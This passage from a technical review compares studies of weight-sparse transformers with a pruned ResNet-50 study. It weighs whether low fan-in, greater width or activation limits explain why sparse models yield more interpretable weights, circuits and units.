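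The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both have two layers and learned from the same simple stories. The OpenAI model by Gao and colleagues learned from Python code, while Pythia-70m learned from a broad collection of text, and the two differ in almost every other respect as well. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could also test Drori's models on their training text. They had to test the OpenAI model on a public collection of Python code because its training data are not public.

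The pair is less closely matched than it appears, however. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe the dense model as having the same architecture as the sparse one. But the only dense model in Drori's post has 128 residual channels, while the sparse models have at least 1,024:

| Residual channels | Share of weights nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
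| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse model is about 98% sparse, which fits the 1,024-channel model. That network was eight times as wide as the dense one, unless they used a dense model that the post doesn't list. Drori also kept only one in four activations in the sparse models, and trained them to match a dense model's internal activations as well as to predict text. The two models may also differ in ability, since Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report only the sparse model's loss. The comparison therefore shows that the whole setup produces weights that are easier to describe, but it cannot show that weight sparsity alone does.

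### An interpretable weight is not an interpretable unit

A unit can be unclear even when the weights leading into it are clear. For example, a person could accurately describe both weights of the earlier unit that responds to dogs and cars, but the unit would still be polysemantic.

A clear unit can also have weights that are hard to describe. In the model by Gao and colleagues, one incoming weight of the neuron that detects double quotation marks scored 0.99 and another scored 0.00.

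*Individual Parameters* gives examples in which weights and units have different descriptions. One neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights. Different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits, so each has a narrower description than the neuron does. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered", has 86 incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Six raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and most of the others respond to punctuation. Looking only at the neuron's highest activations would miss most of this.

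The test also depends on later layers, which network dissection does not involve, because it finds where removing a weight changes the model's predictions. If later layers did not use the neuron for numbers when the text was a date, removing its weights would not change predictions on dates, even if the neuron were highly active there. A robust rate of 9.6% therefore does not mean that 9.6% of the units are interpretable, and the actual share could be higher or lower.

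### Why the results differ from the ResNet-50 study

The table compares the two studies of weight-sparse models with Frankle and Bau's. The fan-in given for the ResNet-50 units is the earlier estimate, which assumes even pruning.

| | Pruned ResNet-50 (Frankle and Bau) | Circuits (Gao and colleagues) | Single weights in Drori's pair (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share remaining | 16.8% when accuracy began to fall | About 0.1% in the sparsest models | About 1.6% |
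| Fan-in | About 86 or 773, depending on the layer | Very low; rule of at least 4 nonzero weights per neuron | About 16 on average in the sparse model; 86 in one neuron |
| Width | Same before and after pruning | Many more neurons than usual | Probably eight times that of the dense model |
| Limit on activations | None | About 1 in 4 nonzero | About 1 in 4 nonzero in the sparse model |
| Capability held fixed? | Yes, down to 16.8% remaining | Yes, equal loss | Not reported |
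| Measure | Units with an IoU above 0.05 | Edges in circuits for 20 tasks | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |

The results use different measures, which is enough to make them compatible. A network's circuits could become smaller and its weights easier to describe without changing the number of units that match a concept. Nobody has measured task circuits in the pruned ResNet-50 networks, or run network dissection or a similar method on matched sparse and dense transformers. Gao and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't contradict Frankle and Bau's, or show that sparser training would have changed the number of matching units they counted.

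Capability does not explain the different outcomes either, at least for circuits. Frankle and Bau's count stayed flat while accuracy held, and Gao and colleagues compared models with equal loss. Capability could still be a factor in the single-weight study, because a weaker model might rely on simpler patterns that are easier to describe.

If the units of weight-sparse transformers are clearer, low fan-in combined with greater width is a plausible cause. Kong and colleagues give a simple argument for why this combination should matter. Their networks learn clauses of four variables each, and two clauses can interfere in a neuron that receives all eight variables. Splitting each neuron in two and dividing its inputs between the halves at random doubles the width without adding input weights. All eight variables then stay together with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, while the four variables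 of a single clause stay together with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. A single clause is therefore 16 times as likely to stay whole as a pair of clauses is, and with enough neurons each clause should stay whole in at least one.

In one experiment, a network with eight neurons had to learn eight clauses, and only four of the clauses had a clear pattern in the network's weights. Splitting the neurons by clause gave all eight clauses a clear pattern and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 99.4% with the same number of nonzero weights. Splitting them randomly raised accuracy to 88.7%. Pruning ResNet-50 reduced the fan-in of its units but added no units, so features that shared a unit could not move to new ones. These tiny logical networks are very different from ResNet-50 and language models, but they show why reducing fan-in without adding units could have less effect.

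Yan and colleagues also combine sparse connections with extra units, but in a model that is already trained. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by a product AB of two sparse matrices, which inserts a new layer of units with few connections on either side. At equal fidelity to the original model, this gave circuits with fewer edges than competing methods. Sparse connections can therefore simplify a circuit even when the model was not trained to be sparse. Here too, though, the researchers compared circuits and did not measure whether the units were clearer than those of the original network.

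The limit on activations is the main alternative explanation, and the evidence for it is more direct because Korznikov and colleagues scored the neurons themselves. ResNet-50 had no such limit, apart from the zeros that ReLU produces. It is unclear whether allowing one activation in four is strict enough to have a similar effect.

The share of weights remaining matters mainly through its effect on fan-in, the number of inputs each unit keeps. Keeping 1.6% of the weights leaves a unit with about 16 inputs if it started with 1,024, but about 74 if it started with 4,608. Drori's neuron for verbs of speech had 86 incoming weights, yet its strongest responses were clear. That is as many weights as the estimate for some ResNet-50 units when accuracy began to fall. Only about 20 of the neuron's weights had measurable effects, so its effective fan-in may have been much lower. But a count of nonzero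 weights alone would not have distinguished it from a typical unit in the pruned ResNet-50.
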